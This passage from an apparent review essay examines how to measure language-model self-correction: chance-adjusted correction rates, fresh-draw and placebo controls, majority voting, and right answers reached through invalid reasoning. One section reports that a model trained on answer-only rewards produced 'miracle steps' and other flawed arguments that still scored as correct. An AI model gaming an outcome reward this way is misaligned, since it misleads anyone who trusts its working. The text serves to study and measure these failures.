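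For GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA with the key, *c* is 13.9/24.2, or 57.4%. Two guesses among four options succeed half the time, so *g* is 50%. The adjustment gives *s* = (0.574 − 0.50)/0.50, or about 15%. On these assumptions, GPT-3.5 worked out the right answer to roughly one in seven of the questions it first got wrong, and its other corrections were lucky guesses.

Teachers use the same idea when they deduct marks for wrong answers. *Check The Scoreboard* describes negative marking that deducts 1/(*n* − 1) of a point for a wrong answer on a question with *n* options, so that a random guess scores zero on average. For a single retry among *n* remaining options, the average mark under this rule equals *s*.

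GPT-4's correction rate with the key was 19%, which the adjustment turns into an *s* of about −61%. A share can't be negative, so the assumption that GPT-4 guessed whenever it didn't know must be wrong. As noted above, it could keep a rejected answer. With two options and an error message, *g* is 100% and the formula divides by zero, because the correction rate then contains no information about reasoning. In the intrinsic case, *g* is *f*/(*m* − 1). This is lower than the baseline with the key, 1/(*m* − 1), unless the model always switches, so using the baseline with the key would subtract too much.

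### Partial knowledge

The adjustment also assumes that a model either corrects its answer without guessing or guesses at random among the remaining options. Suppose a model is told that its answer was wrong and can rule out two of the four remaining options. It then guesses right half the time. With *g* set at 25%, the adjustment gives *s* = (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75 = 33%, although every correct answer was a guess.

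*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measures how much models gain by ruling out options. The test combines the options from several questions about the same passage into one list and asks the model to match each question with its answer. This should not reduce the accuracy of a model that recognizes the right answer, but it makes elimination harder, because a model that had picked the least implausible of four options now has to reject many others, some of which are right answers to the other questions.

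All the models lost accuracy. On QuALITY, a test about long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The longer list of options apparently did not cause the drop, because when Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with right answers to questions about other passages, every text model scored at least as well on QuALITY as on the original multiple-choice questions.

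These were first answers, but a model can also rule out options when it revises. If it does, the adjustment will overrate weak models the most, since they gained the most from ruling out options.

Tempting wrong options can cause the opposite problem, making the adjustment subtract too much. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) examines students' wrong answers on a physics test. On seven questions that few students got right, 89% of the wrong answers in one group and 88% in another matched a known misconception. Across 36 questions, the figures were 68% and 65%. If a model's errors cluster like this, revisions drawn toward the tempting option will succeed less often than *g*. If the tempting option was the first answer and has been ruled out, a guess among the remaining options may succeed more often than *g* implies.

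An experimenter could ask the model which options it rules out before it revises, and then set *g* for each question based on how many options remain. *Check The Scoreboard* includes a scoring method that uses lists of ruled-out options, but these lists are not always reliable. Weaker models more often than stronger ones ruled out the same option they had chosen when asked for a single answer, and Llama 3.1 models tended not to rule out any options.

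### A test on very hard questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a good place to look for lucky corrections, because models' first answers there can be worse than random guesses. Each multiple-choice question has five or more options and went to expert review only if the leading models of the time did worse on average than random guessing. Phan, Gatti and colleagues warn that small changes in accuracy near zero are weak evidence of progress.

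On the 200 questions that Stav and colleagues used, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. If its second answers were no more likely to be right where the first had been right, the two results would be statistically independent, and the expected shares would follow from the two accuracies alone:

- wrong then right: 0.89 × 0.135 = 12.0%
- right then wrong: 0.11 × 0.865 = 9.5%

Haiku repaired 22 answers (11.0% of questions) and spoiled 17 (8.5%), where independence predicts about 24 and 19. The table gives the same calculation for all five models, with the predicted shares in brackets.

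| Model | First accuracy | Revised accuracy | Right both times | Wrong then right | Right then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 9.5% | 12.5% | 3.5% (1.2%) | 9.0% (11.3%) | 6.0% (8.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 2.5% (1.5%) | 11.0% (12.0%) | 8.5% (9.5%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 5.0% (2.7%) | 15.0% (17.3%) | 8.5% (10.8%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 23.5% | 8.0% (3.9%) | 15.5% (19.6%) | 8.5% (12.6%) |
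| Gemini Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 24.8% (12.1%) | 10.6% (23.3%) | 9.3% (22.1%) |

Once the two accuracies are fixed, all the shares differ from their predicted values by the same amount, so each row provides only one test. For Haiku, that test compares the 5 questions it got right both times with the expected 3. If its first and second answers were independent, it would get 5 or more right both times about 15% of the time.

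Gemini Pro, by contrast, kept 73% of its right answers. If its revised answers were independent of its first ones, only 35% would still have been right. Its percentages correspond to 161 questions instead of 200, probably because Stav and colleagues left out questions on which a model returned no response. Even in this smaller set, it answered 40 questions correctly both times, compared with the 19 or 20 expected under independence.

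Mistral Large also kept more right answers than independence predicts, but its results fit random switching, since a random switcher leaves some answers alone. With at least five options, random switching makes the right-to-wrong rate at least four times the raw correction rate. The ratio was a little over 6 for both Mistral Large and Haiku, about what seven options would give. It was 3.6 for DeepSeek V3.1, 2.8 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 1.7 for Gemini Pro. Chance could explain DeepSeek's small shortfall from 4, but Gemini Pro clearly chose better than a random switcher would.

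Haiku's results are therefore consistent with answering again without using its first attempt, but they do not prove that it did so. With only 22 right first answers, the test could easily miss a moderate connection between the two attempts. The counts would also be the same if Haiku found real errors in some of the 22 answers it repaired but changed other right answers to wrong ones because of bad critiques.

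Gemini Pro's result also doesn't prove that its review worked. Some questions are easier for a model, and it tends to get those right on both attempts even if it never looks at its first answer.

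## Whether the critique did the work or the extra attempt did

Lucky corrections also happen on questions without answer options. Language models usually pick each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A model that solves the train problem six times in ten will sometimes answer 200 km first and 240 km second without detecting any error in its first answer.

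A fresh draw is a new attempt at the same question in which the model doesn't see the first answer or any critique. If fresh draws correct as many wrong answers as revision does, the correction rate is not evidence that the critique helped.

### The correction rate of a fresh draw

Let *p* be the probability that a model solves a particular question on one attempt. If its two attempts at that question are independent, it fails and then succeeds with probability (1 − *p*) × *p*. Writing E for the average over all questions on the test gives

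fresh-draw correction rate = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / E[1 − *p*]

Take a test of 100 questions where *p* is 0.5 for half of them and 0.1 for the other half. The expected counts are:

| Questions | Wrong at first | Wrong then right | Right then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with *p* = 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 with *p* = 0.1 | 45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| All 100 | 70 | 17 | 17 |

The correction rate is 17/70, or 24%, but accuracy is 30% both times, so the net gain is zero.

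The correction rate is below 30% because hard questions make up half of the test but account for 45 of the 70 errors. If *m* is the average accuracy and Var(*p*) is the variance of *p* across questions, the formula becomes *m* − Var(*p*)/(1 − *m*). Fresh draws would correct 30% of errors if every question had *p* = 0.3, but none if the model always solved 30 of the questions and never solved the other 70.

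Accuracy therefore gives only an upper limit on the fresh-draw rate, and an experimenter has to sample each question more than once to estimate the rate itself. If the model answers each question *K* times independently and gets *r* of those answers right, the estimate is the sum of *r*(*K* − *r*)/(*K* − 1) over all questions, divided by the sum of (*K* − *r*) over all questions.

### Retrying only the wrong answers

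If the experimenter instead sends back only the 70 wrong answers, fresh draws still correct 17 of them, but no right answer can become wrong. Accuracy therefore rises from 30% to 47%, even though the model has not become any better at finding errors. With up to 15 attempts per question, stopping at the first right answer, accuracy would reach about 90%. Doctors see the same selection effect when they retest only patients with a high blood-pressure reading, because some of the second readings will be lower without any treatment.

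*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports a "recovery rate", the share of low-scoring responses that reach a passing score after the model is asked to reconsider from a causal perspective. This rate can count a response as a recovery when it first scored low only by bad luck. The study also compares scores before and after the request on all 60 cases per model, which would reveal responses that got worse.

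If every question is retried, fresh attempts alone should improve about as many answers as they spoil. In *MatSciBench*, five models without extended thinking improved 233 answers by self-correction and worsened 342. An even split of those 575 changes would be about 288 each, give or take 12, so reviewing the answers apparently did harm. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticized something correct.

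### Fifteen guesses at a graph

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, ran an early experiment that separated the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts. They asked GPT-4 to colour 100 small graphs so that no two connected points had the same colour, a task that is hard to do but easy for a program to check.

| Method | Graphs solved |
|---|---|
| One answer | 16% |
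| Up to 15 rounds of GPT-4's own criticism | 1% |
| Up to 15 rounds of feedback from a checking program | about 40% |
| 15 independent answers, with the program picking out any correct one | 40% |

The program's feedback was a bare message that the answer was wrong, the first error, or a full list of errors. All three worked about equally well. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gain came from the extra attempts, combined with a program that could check whether an answer was correct.

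GPT-4's own criticism did so badly because GPT-4 could not recognize a correct colouring. It produced one at some point in 40 of the 100 runs. In 39 of those runs, it rejected the correct colouring by reporting conflicts that did not exist. In the other, the correct colouring came after the last round of criticism and stood as the final answer. In a separate test, GPT-4 accepted two of 100 correct colourings.

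With only 100 graphs, a result of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The methods also differed in temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. It was 0 for the revisions and 1 for the 15 independent answers, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of feedback.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) added three tasks in a follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, it must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names disguised. The table gives the share of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved. A program checked the answers in every column but the first.

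| Task | One answer | Feedback: wrong | Feedback: first error | 15 fresh draws | 25 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

The kind of feedback mattered on Blocksworld, where naming the first error led to 27 more solved problems than a bare message and 19 more than 15 fresh draws. Stechly and colleagues' statement that it made very little difference is fair only for the other three tasks. GPT-4's own criticism also raised its Blocksworld score, from 40% to 55%, but lowered its score on the other three tasks. Feedback on a plan may be easier to use because it identifies an impossible move and the reason it is impossible.

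### Seeing the failed attempt

A fresh draw differs from a revision in two ways, because it leaves out both the critique and the first answer. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated these on 378 programming tasks, borrowing the idea of a placebo from medicine. When a program failed its tests, the model got up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions:

- fresh draw: the original task only
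- placebo: the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect
- feedback: the failed program and the test output
- reflection: the same as feedback, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words first

The pass rates imply these correction rates for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, measured in billions of parameters:

| Model size | Fresh draw | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
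| 1.5 | 42% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 3 | 45% | 28% | 34% | 36% |
| 7 | 38% | 32% | 35% | 41% |

For the smallest model, feedback raised the share of tasks solved by 12.2 percentage points compared with no retry. Fresh draws raised it by 6.1 points more than feedback did. The test output made no statistically significant difference beyond the placebo at any model size.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to edit it instead of trying another approach. When models could see their previous attempt, 33 to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, depending on the model and condition, compared with 2 to 14% of fresh draws. The loss was smaller for models whose first programs were better, and at 7 billion parameters the differences between fresh draws and the best revision condition could be due to chance. Current leading models are far stronger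 than any of these, so anchoring may hurt them little or not at all.

Results from other experiments on code are less uniform. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compares repair with independent sampling at an equal number of samples and reports that repair is not always better, especially with few samples. Verma also mentions placebo-controlled work on even smaller models in which the content of the feedback did help.

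### Revision against a majority vote

In most of the experiments above, a program identified a correct answer as soon as the model produced one. Without such a program, someone with several independently generated answers still has to choose among them. A common method, known as majority voting or self-consistency, is to take the most frequent answer. It uses no critique, so it shows how much extra attempts alone can raise accuracy.

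Huang and colleagues used it to test multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for two rounds on the full GSM8K test. A single answer scored 76.7%.

| Responses per question | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Voting did better than debate when both used the same number of responses, which was six for one round of debate and nine for two. Debate did better than a single answer and slightly better than a vote among three, but it used more responses than either. Going from six responses to nine added 2.9 points to voting and nothing to debate.

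Methods that generate the same number of responses can still generate different numbers of tokens (words or pieces of words), since critiques and solutions differ in length. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counted every token each method generated and compared the method with voting at the same total. In 36 comparisons on two mathematics tests, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, no method was reliably better than voting. The method was reliably worse in ten comparisons after a correction for testing several methods in each setting, and in two after a stricter correction across all 36.

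Self-Refine, with three rounds of critique and rewriting, scored below voting in all six settings. In five, its accuracy equaled that of a single answer at temperature 0, so the critiques apparently either changed very few answers or spoiled as many as they fixed. In the sixth, Self-Refine scored 58.7% and the single answer 61.3%. Self-Refine therefore trailed voting mostly because voting improved on the single answer, and much less because the critiques made answers worse.

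Another method in Mirzaei's study, Reflexion, retries only when the model labels its own answer wrong. The smallest model labeled every answer right, so it never retried, and its score was the score of a single attempt. An experimenter who doesn't record how often a model revises could mistake that score for a measure of how well revision works.

A vote using the same amount of compute is a demanding comparison, and losing to it doesn't prove that a critique is useless. Self-Refine makes seven calls to the model. It could beat one fresh draw, which would mean the critiques helped, and still lose to a vote among seven. The comparison with a single fresh draw therefore tests whether the critique had any effect, and the comparison with voting helps in deciding how to use a fixed amount of compute. Voting also needs answers that can match exactly, so it can't be used for essays, and it is a weak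 baseline on tasks like graph colouring, where different correct answers can split the vote.

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that critiques help. Adding a critique stage to repeated refinement raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 55.6% to 58.0% on 500 competition problems and from 0% to 6.67% on a harder set, AIME 2025. The second gain is two problems out of 30. The paper takes these gains as evidence that the critique did more than add tokens, but that conclusion requires a comparison with a version that uses as many tokens without critiques.

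### Were the gains in writing test items due to chance?

In the October 2025 experiment described earlier, eight models wrote items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, and the share of valid items rose from 23% to 44% after reflection. Weatherhead and colleagues argue that most of this gain came from having another attempt. Their main evidence is that about 85% of failed retries repeated the same kind of fault.

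This evidence concerns only the retries that failed. Suppose a model finds and repairs the fault in 28 of 100 rejected items, but misses the fault in the other 72 and mostly repeats it. The repeat rate among its failures would be high even though every success was a real repair, and a model that succeeded 28 times by luck could have the same rate.

The permutation test behind the chance benchmark of about 75% has the same limitation. The observed repetition is clearly above the test's 95% range for chance, which is 72.1 to 77.3%. However, the benchmark pools all eight models, so a model with a habitual fault would exceed it even on fresh draws. The test shows that faults persisted, which is a real weakness in the models' reflection, but it does not cover the successes.

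Weatherhead and colleagues also point out that the model was more likely to recover at least one failed item in sessions that had more of them. Both chance and real repair would produce this pattern, because those sessions gave the model more items to recover.

The plain-retry condition is better evidence. Here the models replaced their failed items without any written reflection to guide them. If each of the 197 rejected items got one retry under every method, the published failure counts imply these success rates:

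| Retry method | Failed retries | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 143 | 27% |
| With step-by-step instructions | 150 | 24% |
| With keywords | 146 | 26% |
| With an explanation of the failure | 128 | 35% |

Instructions and keywords did no better than a plain retry, which supports the view that the extra attempt produced most of the gain. Explanations did somewhat better, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it was not significant in six of the eight models when each was taken separately. A plain retry is not quite an independent attempt, because the model has information about which items failed.

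First-attempt success rates offer another rough check. In half of the sessions, the models had to invent items, and 17% of their first attempts were valid. The scores before and after reflection imply that retries succeeded for about 13% of the rejected items. Simply trying again could explain that, since rejected items come disproportionately from models and prompts with low success rates. In the other half, the models had to find existing trick questions that were not part of the test. Their first attempts were valid 29% of the time, but retries succeeded for about 44% of the rejected items. Simply trying again at the original success rate would succeed for at most 29%, so something else in the retry must have helped, perhaps just being told that particular questions were unacceptable.

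Chance is therefore a good explanation for the invented items and for most methods of reflection, but not for the whole gain.

### Changing who appears to have made the error

*The Self-Correction Illusion* provides evidence that what a model sees before its second attempt can matter a great deal. The experimenters planted a false statement, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check that reasoning. In other conditions, they presented the same statement, character for character, as a user message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory.

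On 30 arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B identified the planted statement as wrong 16.7% of the time when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. Adding a copy labelled as memory raised this to 70.0%. Repeating the original condition with five random seeds gave 16.0%, so retrying the same audit would not have produced the increase. Putting the second copy in the model's own reasoning instead raised the rate only to 23.3%, which suggests that the label mattered more than the repetition.

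These percentages count only explicit rejections of the false statement. The share of right final answers rose from 76.7% to 80.0% with the memory label, a difference well within chance. For Llama-3.3-70B, explicit correction rose from 0% to 86.7%. Its share of right final answers fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, but that drop was not statistically significant either.

The result is strong evidence that a model's response to an error depends on more than how many attempts it gets, but it is not evidence that relabelling corrects more wrong answers. The errors were planted, and the experimenters used only problems on which the model had not flagged the error before the audit request, so the effect on a model's natural mistakes could be smaller.

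### What the control must hold fixed

A difference between revision and a fresh draw can be attributed to the review only if the two conditions otherwise match, including in model, questions and temperature. The temperature must be above 0, because at 0 Verma's models returned the same program on every fresh draw, so the control would have corrected nothing.

The instructions must match too. If the review prompt explains the task more fully or asks for a clearer answer format, the fresh draw needs the same wording. Otherwise, revision will get credit for gains that come from better instructions or from fewer of the unreadable answers that Chen and colleagues describe. The length limit also matters, because *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that reply length determines whether a model corrects itself or gives in when challenged.

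Both conditions also need the same rule for stopping and choosing an answer. If an answer key or a test program ends the revision at the first success, it must end the fresh draws at the first success too. If the experimenter has the model revise only wrong answers, the fresh draws should cover only those same questions. The comparison is then fair, although it can't measure how many right answers revision would make wrong.

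Several versions of the second attempt can separate the effects of the first answer, the presence of a critique and its content:

| Second attempt | What the model sees besides the question | Effect measured against the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | nothing | – |
| Placebo | its first answer and a neutral request to review it | seeing the first answer |
| Mismatched critique | its first answer and a critique of a different answer | having text in the form of a critique |
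| Real critique | its first answer and the critique of that answer | the content of the critique |

The mismatched critique follows a design in *Form, Not Content?* (2026), which keeps the form of the feedback but removes the information about the error or replaces it with information from another task. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) also separates the failed program from the facts about how it ran, using placebos with the same template and number of bullet points. Verma's placebo told the model that its answer was wrong, but a placebo in a test of intrinsic self-correction should not, because that is outside information.

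### What the control cannot show about one answer

Suppose revision corrects 40% of a model's errors and a fresh draw corrects 24%. Then revision succeeds where the fresh draw fails on at least 16% of the errors, and on as many as 40% if the two succeed on entirely different questions. So the fresh draw misses somewhere between two-fifths and all of the questions that revision corrects, and the two rates alone aren't enough to narrow that range.

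Equal rates are just as ambiguous. If both methods correct 24% of errors, the critique may have had no effect, or it may have fixed some answers while making the model keep its mistakes on others. The graph-colouring result of 40% for both feedback and independent answers is ambiguous in the same way, unless the model solved the same graphs with both methods.

More fresh draws can narrow the plausible range of *p* for a particular question. If a model fails all 50 fresh draws, *p* is probably below 6%, and a right answer on revision is unlikely to be luck. If it succeeds on 25 of the 50, a right answer on revision provides almost no evidence about whether the critique helped. Even a low *p* can produce several lucky answers across many questions. At *p* = 2%, one fresh draw on each of 200 questions would solve about four. A correction that fresh draws almost never produce may still rest on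 faulty reasoning, so the experimenter also has to check the steps.

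## Right answers reached through wrong working

Two of the train revisions, the cancelling errors and the silent switch, reach the right answer of 240 km, but their traces contain a false or unsupported step. Models also reach right answers this way on their first attempt, and almost all the available measurements are of first attempts.

### How a faulty argument ends at the right answer

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined right answers to competition mathematics problems from a model with 4 billion parameters. Its training had rewarded right final answers and ignored the working. Four annotators reviewed the solutions, and the flaws fell into six classes:

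| Class | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant error | The model finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x. | 15 |
| Unchecked precondition | The model divides by x without checking that x is not zero. The solution is x = 2, so the division was allowed. | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | The model reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes. | 22 |
| Miracle step | After some confused working, the model writes x = 1003 with no derivation. | 21 |
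| Unverified assumption | The model assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the triangle with the largest area happens to be. | 18 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | The model checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is. | 21 |

These flaws involve very different amounts of luck. Crossing out digits is a bad method that would also wrongly turn 12/24 into 1/4. The unchecked division needs only one more line to justify it, and the sign error could not have changed an absolute value. In the train problem, the cancelling errors are a numerical coincidence, and the silent switch is a miracle step.

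One solution can contain several flaws. On a problem asking for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation, the model tried two pairs that failed and then abruptly proposed the right one. It checked this pair only for n = 1 and ruled out other pairs with a miscalculation.

To investigate where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems where the working had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where it had other flaws. The researchers suggest that the model has partly memorized answers from its training data and jumps to them when a derivation fails. But a list of 64 answers could also include the right one through good guesses, and Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

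A model can guess a predictable answer without having memorized it. For *CHAMP*, Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024) collected 270 competition problems and rewrote proofs as questions with short answers. "Prove that this expression is at least 1", for example, became "What is its smallest value?", which a model can answer without proving anything. Always giving the most common answer for each answer type, such as a number or yes/no, would score 33.0%, more than the 28.5% GPT-3.5 scored by working through the problems. Mao and colleagues also marked the first wrong step in 540 model solutions and report that right answers often came with wrong steps.

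### Rewarding sound steps

Training that rewards only right answers also rewards the faulty arguments that lead to them. Mang and colleagues therefore trained another copy of their base model with a different reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each training problem, and a small model used it to score each solution from 0 to 10.

The two models made up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. The model rewarded for answers produced at least one solution with a right answer and sound working for 26.7% of the problems, and the model rewarded for sound steps did so for 62.6%. When right answers counted regardless of the working, the scores were 57.9% and 83.9%.

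Gemini wrote the marking schemes and judged whether the solutions were sound. Its verdicts generally matched those of human annotators, who found no sign that it favoured the new model. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, even a judge that occasionally passes a flawed solution has many chances to do so, which probably inflates both verified scores.

With the new training, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 across four tests, unchecked preconditions from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions. Counting only irrelevant errors would therefore make the model's reasoning appear worse after the training.

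### Flawed working under repeated sampling

Standard practice has long been to grade a model's solution by its final answer and ignore the working. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, which introduced Minerva, a Google model for mathematics and science. They also drew up to 256 solutions per problem and took a majority vote. They contrasted this with pass@k, a more generous measure that counts a problem as solved if any of *k* solutions has the right answer.

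In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how flawed working affects such measures. Their annotators checked solutions with correct answers, written by Llama and Qwen models, for missing steps, faulty logic, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts. The annotators could ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer.

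Sampling more solutions and using another model to pick the best one raised accuracy, but some of the right answers still came from flawed solutions. Many more answers counted as right under pass@k than under this selection method, and a substantially larger share of them came from flawed solutions. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, this share was also higher on harder tests.

Larger models did not always have a smaller flawed share. On AIME problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics did better than the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B, mainly because the Llama model skipped more steps and made more logical errors. The annotators counted missing steps as flaws, so part of this difference may come from how fully each model writes out its working.

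### A program that checks every step

Annotators can disagree about what counts as a flaw. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, instead used problems whose solutions a program can check. The problems come from iGSM, a generator of artificial grade-school word problems that also records which quantities each solution needs. In one of them, a manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine), a salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and a manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh contains. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts:

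- ilea per manatee: 18
- manatees in the marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
- salivary glands per manatee: 21
- organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, remainder 16
- organs in the marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, remainder 14

The program checks that the trace defines every name before using it, that each step uses exactly the quantities the problem requires, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity the question asks for. Suppose a model adds the 18 ilea to the number of manatees instead of to the number of salivary glands. Both numbers are 21, so the arithmetic is right and the answer is still 14, but the program rejects the step because it uses the wrong quantity.

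The program also misses some errors, because it does not check how a step combines its quantities. It passed one trace that multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile.

Puduppully and colleagues trained small 124-million-parameter models on problems of up to 15 operations with valid solutions, then tested them on longer problems, 4,096 at each length. The last column in the table is derived from their counts.

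| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Share of right answers | Share of invalid traces that ended right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% | 32% |
| 21 | 3,185 | 397 | 12.5% | 33% |
| 22 | 2,776 | 595 | 21.4% | 34% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% | 32% |

Beyond the training range, about a third of invalid traces reached the right answer at every length, so the share of right answers with invalid working rose only because the model wrote more invalid traces. Doubling the training hardly reduced this share, which was still about 29% at 23 operations.

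Of the 750 invalid traces at that length, the program could not read 352, sometimes because of an error as small as a capital letter in place of a lowercase one. Another 14 had errors such as a reference to the wrong symbol. The other 384 had no such errors and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity led to the same value as the right one, as in the manatee example. In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. In 20, the wrong value carried through to the end and still gave the right answer.

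Such coincidences are more likely in iGSM than in ordinary arithmetic because iGSM has only 23 possible values, and zeros are so common that a model could score about 15% by always answering zero. The 31.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary mathematics or much larger models. The increase with length is more informative, since these models were trained only on valid traces and still wrote many invalid ones on unfamiliar problems.

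A right answer can even come with a trace that has nothing to do with the question. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on problems paired with solutions to different problems. The model never wrote a valid trace, but it correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, mostly short ones. Its accuracy was only 20% on problems with 15 operations.

### Language models as judges

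*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports much higher rates for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three other language models scored each reasoning step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and Advani called a solution flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this rule, 50.2% of Mistral-7B's right answers had flawed reasoning, as did 55.2% of Llama-3-8B's and 69.3% of Qwen-2.5-7B's. The highest single rate was 83.8%, for Qwen on HotpotQA.

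An average score doesn't reliably show whether an argument holds. A four-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step solution with one wrong step scores 0.8 and passes. In either solution, the wrong step could be essential to the answer or have no effect on it. The range of 50 to 69% therefore doesn't show how often an answer depended on a false step.

Advani gives a serious example. A model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the two errors cancel, as they do in the train problem.

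Advani suggests that Qwen did worst because its longer solutions gave it more chances to make errors, but extra steps lower an average only if they are worse than the rest. The results also depend on the judges' accuracy. Advani reports substantial agreement between raters on 500 steps, but judges can agree and still make the same mistakes.

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four language models examine 1,920 solutions together and agree on a list of defects. The model nemotron-3-super had written the solutions for the 30 problems of AIME 2026. The jury found at least a minor defect in 505 (32.9%) of the 1,536 solutions with right answers.

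The jury also rated how serious each defect was. Solutions with right answers averaged 0.17 "fatal" defects, compared with 2.31 for solutions with wrong answers. So at most 17% of the right-answer solutions had a fatal defect, and fewer if some had several. No one checked these severity ratings against human judgement. The solutions were also very long, averaging about 13,000 tokens, so they could contain many false starts that the final answer does not depend on.

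### Errors that carry the argument

To estimate how many right answers are lucky, a study has to record how each error affects the argument. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* for 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They also used the solutions to test automatic checkers.

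An error was any false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the model's own earlier working, even if the model later corrected the claim or never used it. A plausible claim without a justification did not count as an error. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained an error.

| Role of the error | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected later, or part of an abandoned approach | 8 | The model gives the rank of a matrix as one, then calculates the right value several steps later. |
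| About something the question did not ask for | 7 | The model misdescribes the phase of a wave when the question asks for its amplitude. |
| Calculation error that leaves the answer unchanged | 7 | The same unwanted factor, 1 or −1, appears in two places and cancels. |
| Load-bearing | 2 | The two cases below. |

A load-bearing error is one that the written argument for the answer depends on. One of the two cases concerned a mute, a small weight that players attach to the bridge of a violin. The task was to identify which group of quantities in a model of the violin the mute changes, and whether the last quantity in the group, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. The reason given for "down" in the solution was that an amplitude decreases, but the amplitude was a different member of the group. The answer was still right, because the added weight also lowers the frequency. Yeadon and colleagues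 had excluded multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder, but this part of the question still had only two possible answers.

The other case came from a theory with extra dimensions of space. The question asked how many eigenvalues of an equation lie below 14. The solution wrongly claimed that all eigenvalues except zero come in identical pairs, and it also used a wrong frequency. It counted zero and one pair, which made three. The two values in the supposed pair are different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so three was right. With a cut-off of 11.8, the correct count would have been two, but counting zero plus identical pairs can only give an odd number.

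Errors that the final answer depended on therefore appeared in 2 of 154 right answers, or 1.3%, and errors of any kind in 15.6%. Two cases are too few for a precise rate. Treating the solutions as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 4.6%, and Yeadon and colleagues present the cases only as illustrations. Classifying the errors is also partly a matter of judgement. Counting the seven harmless calculation errors as lucky too would raise the share to 5.8%.

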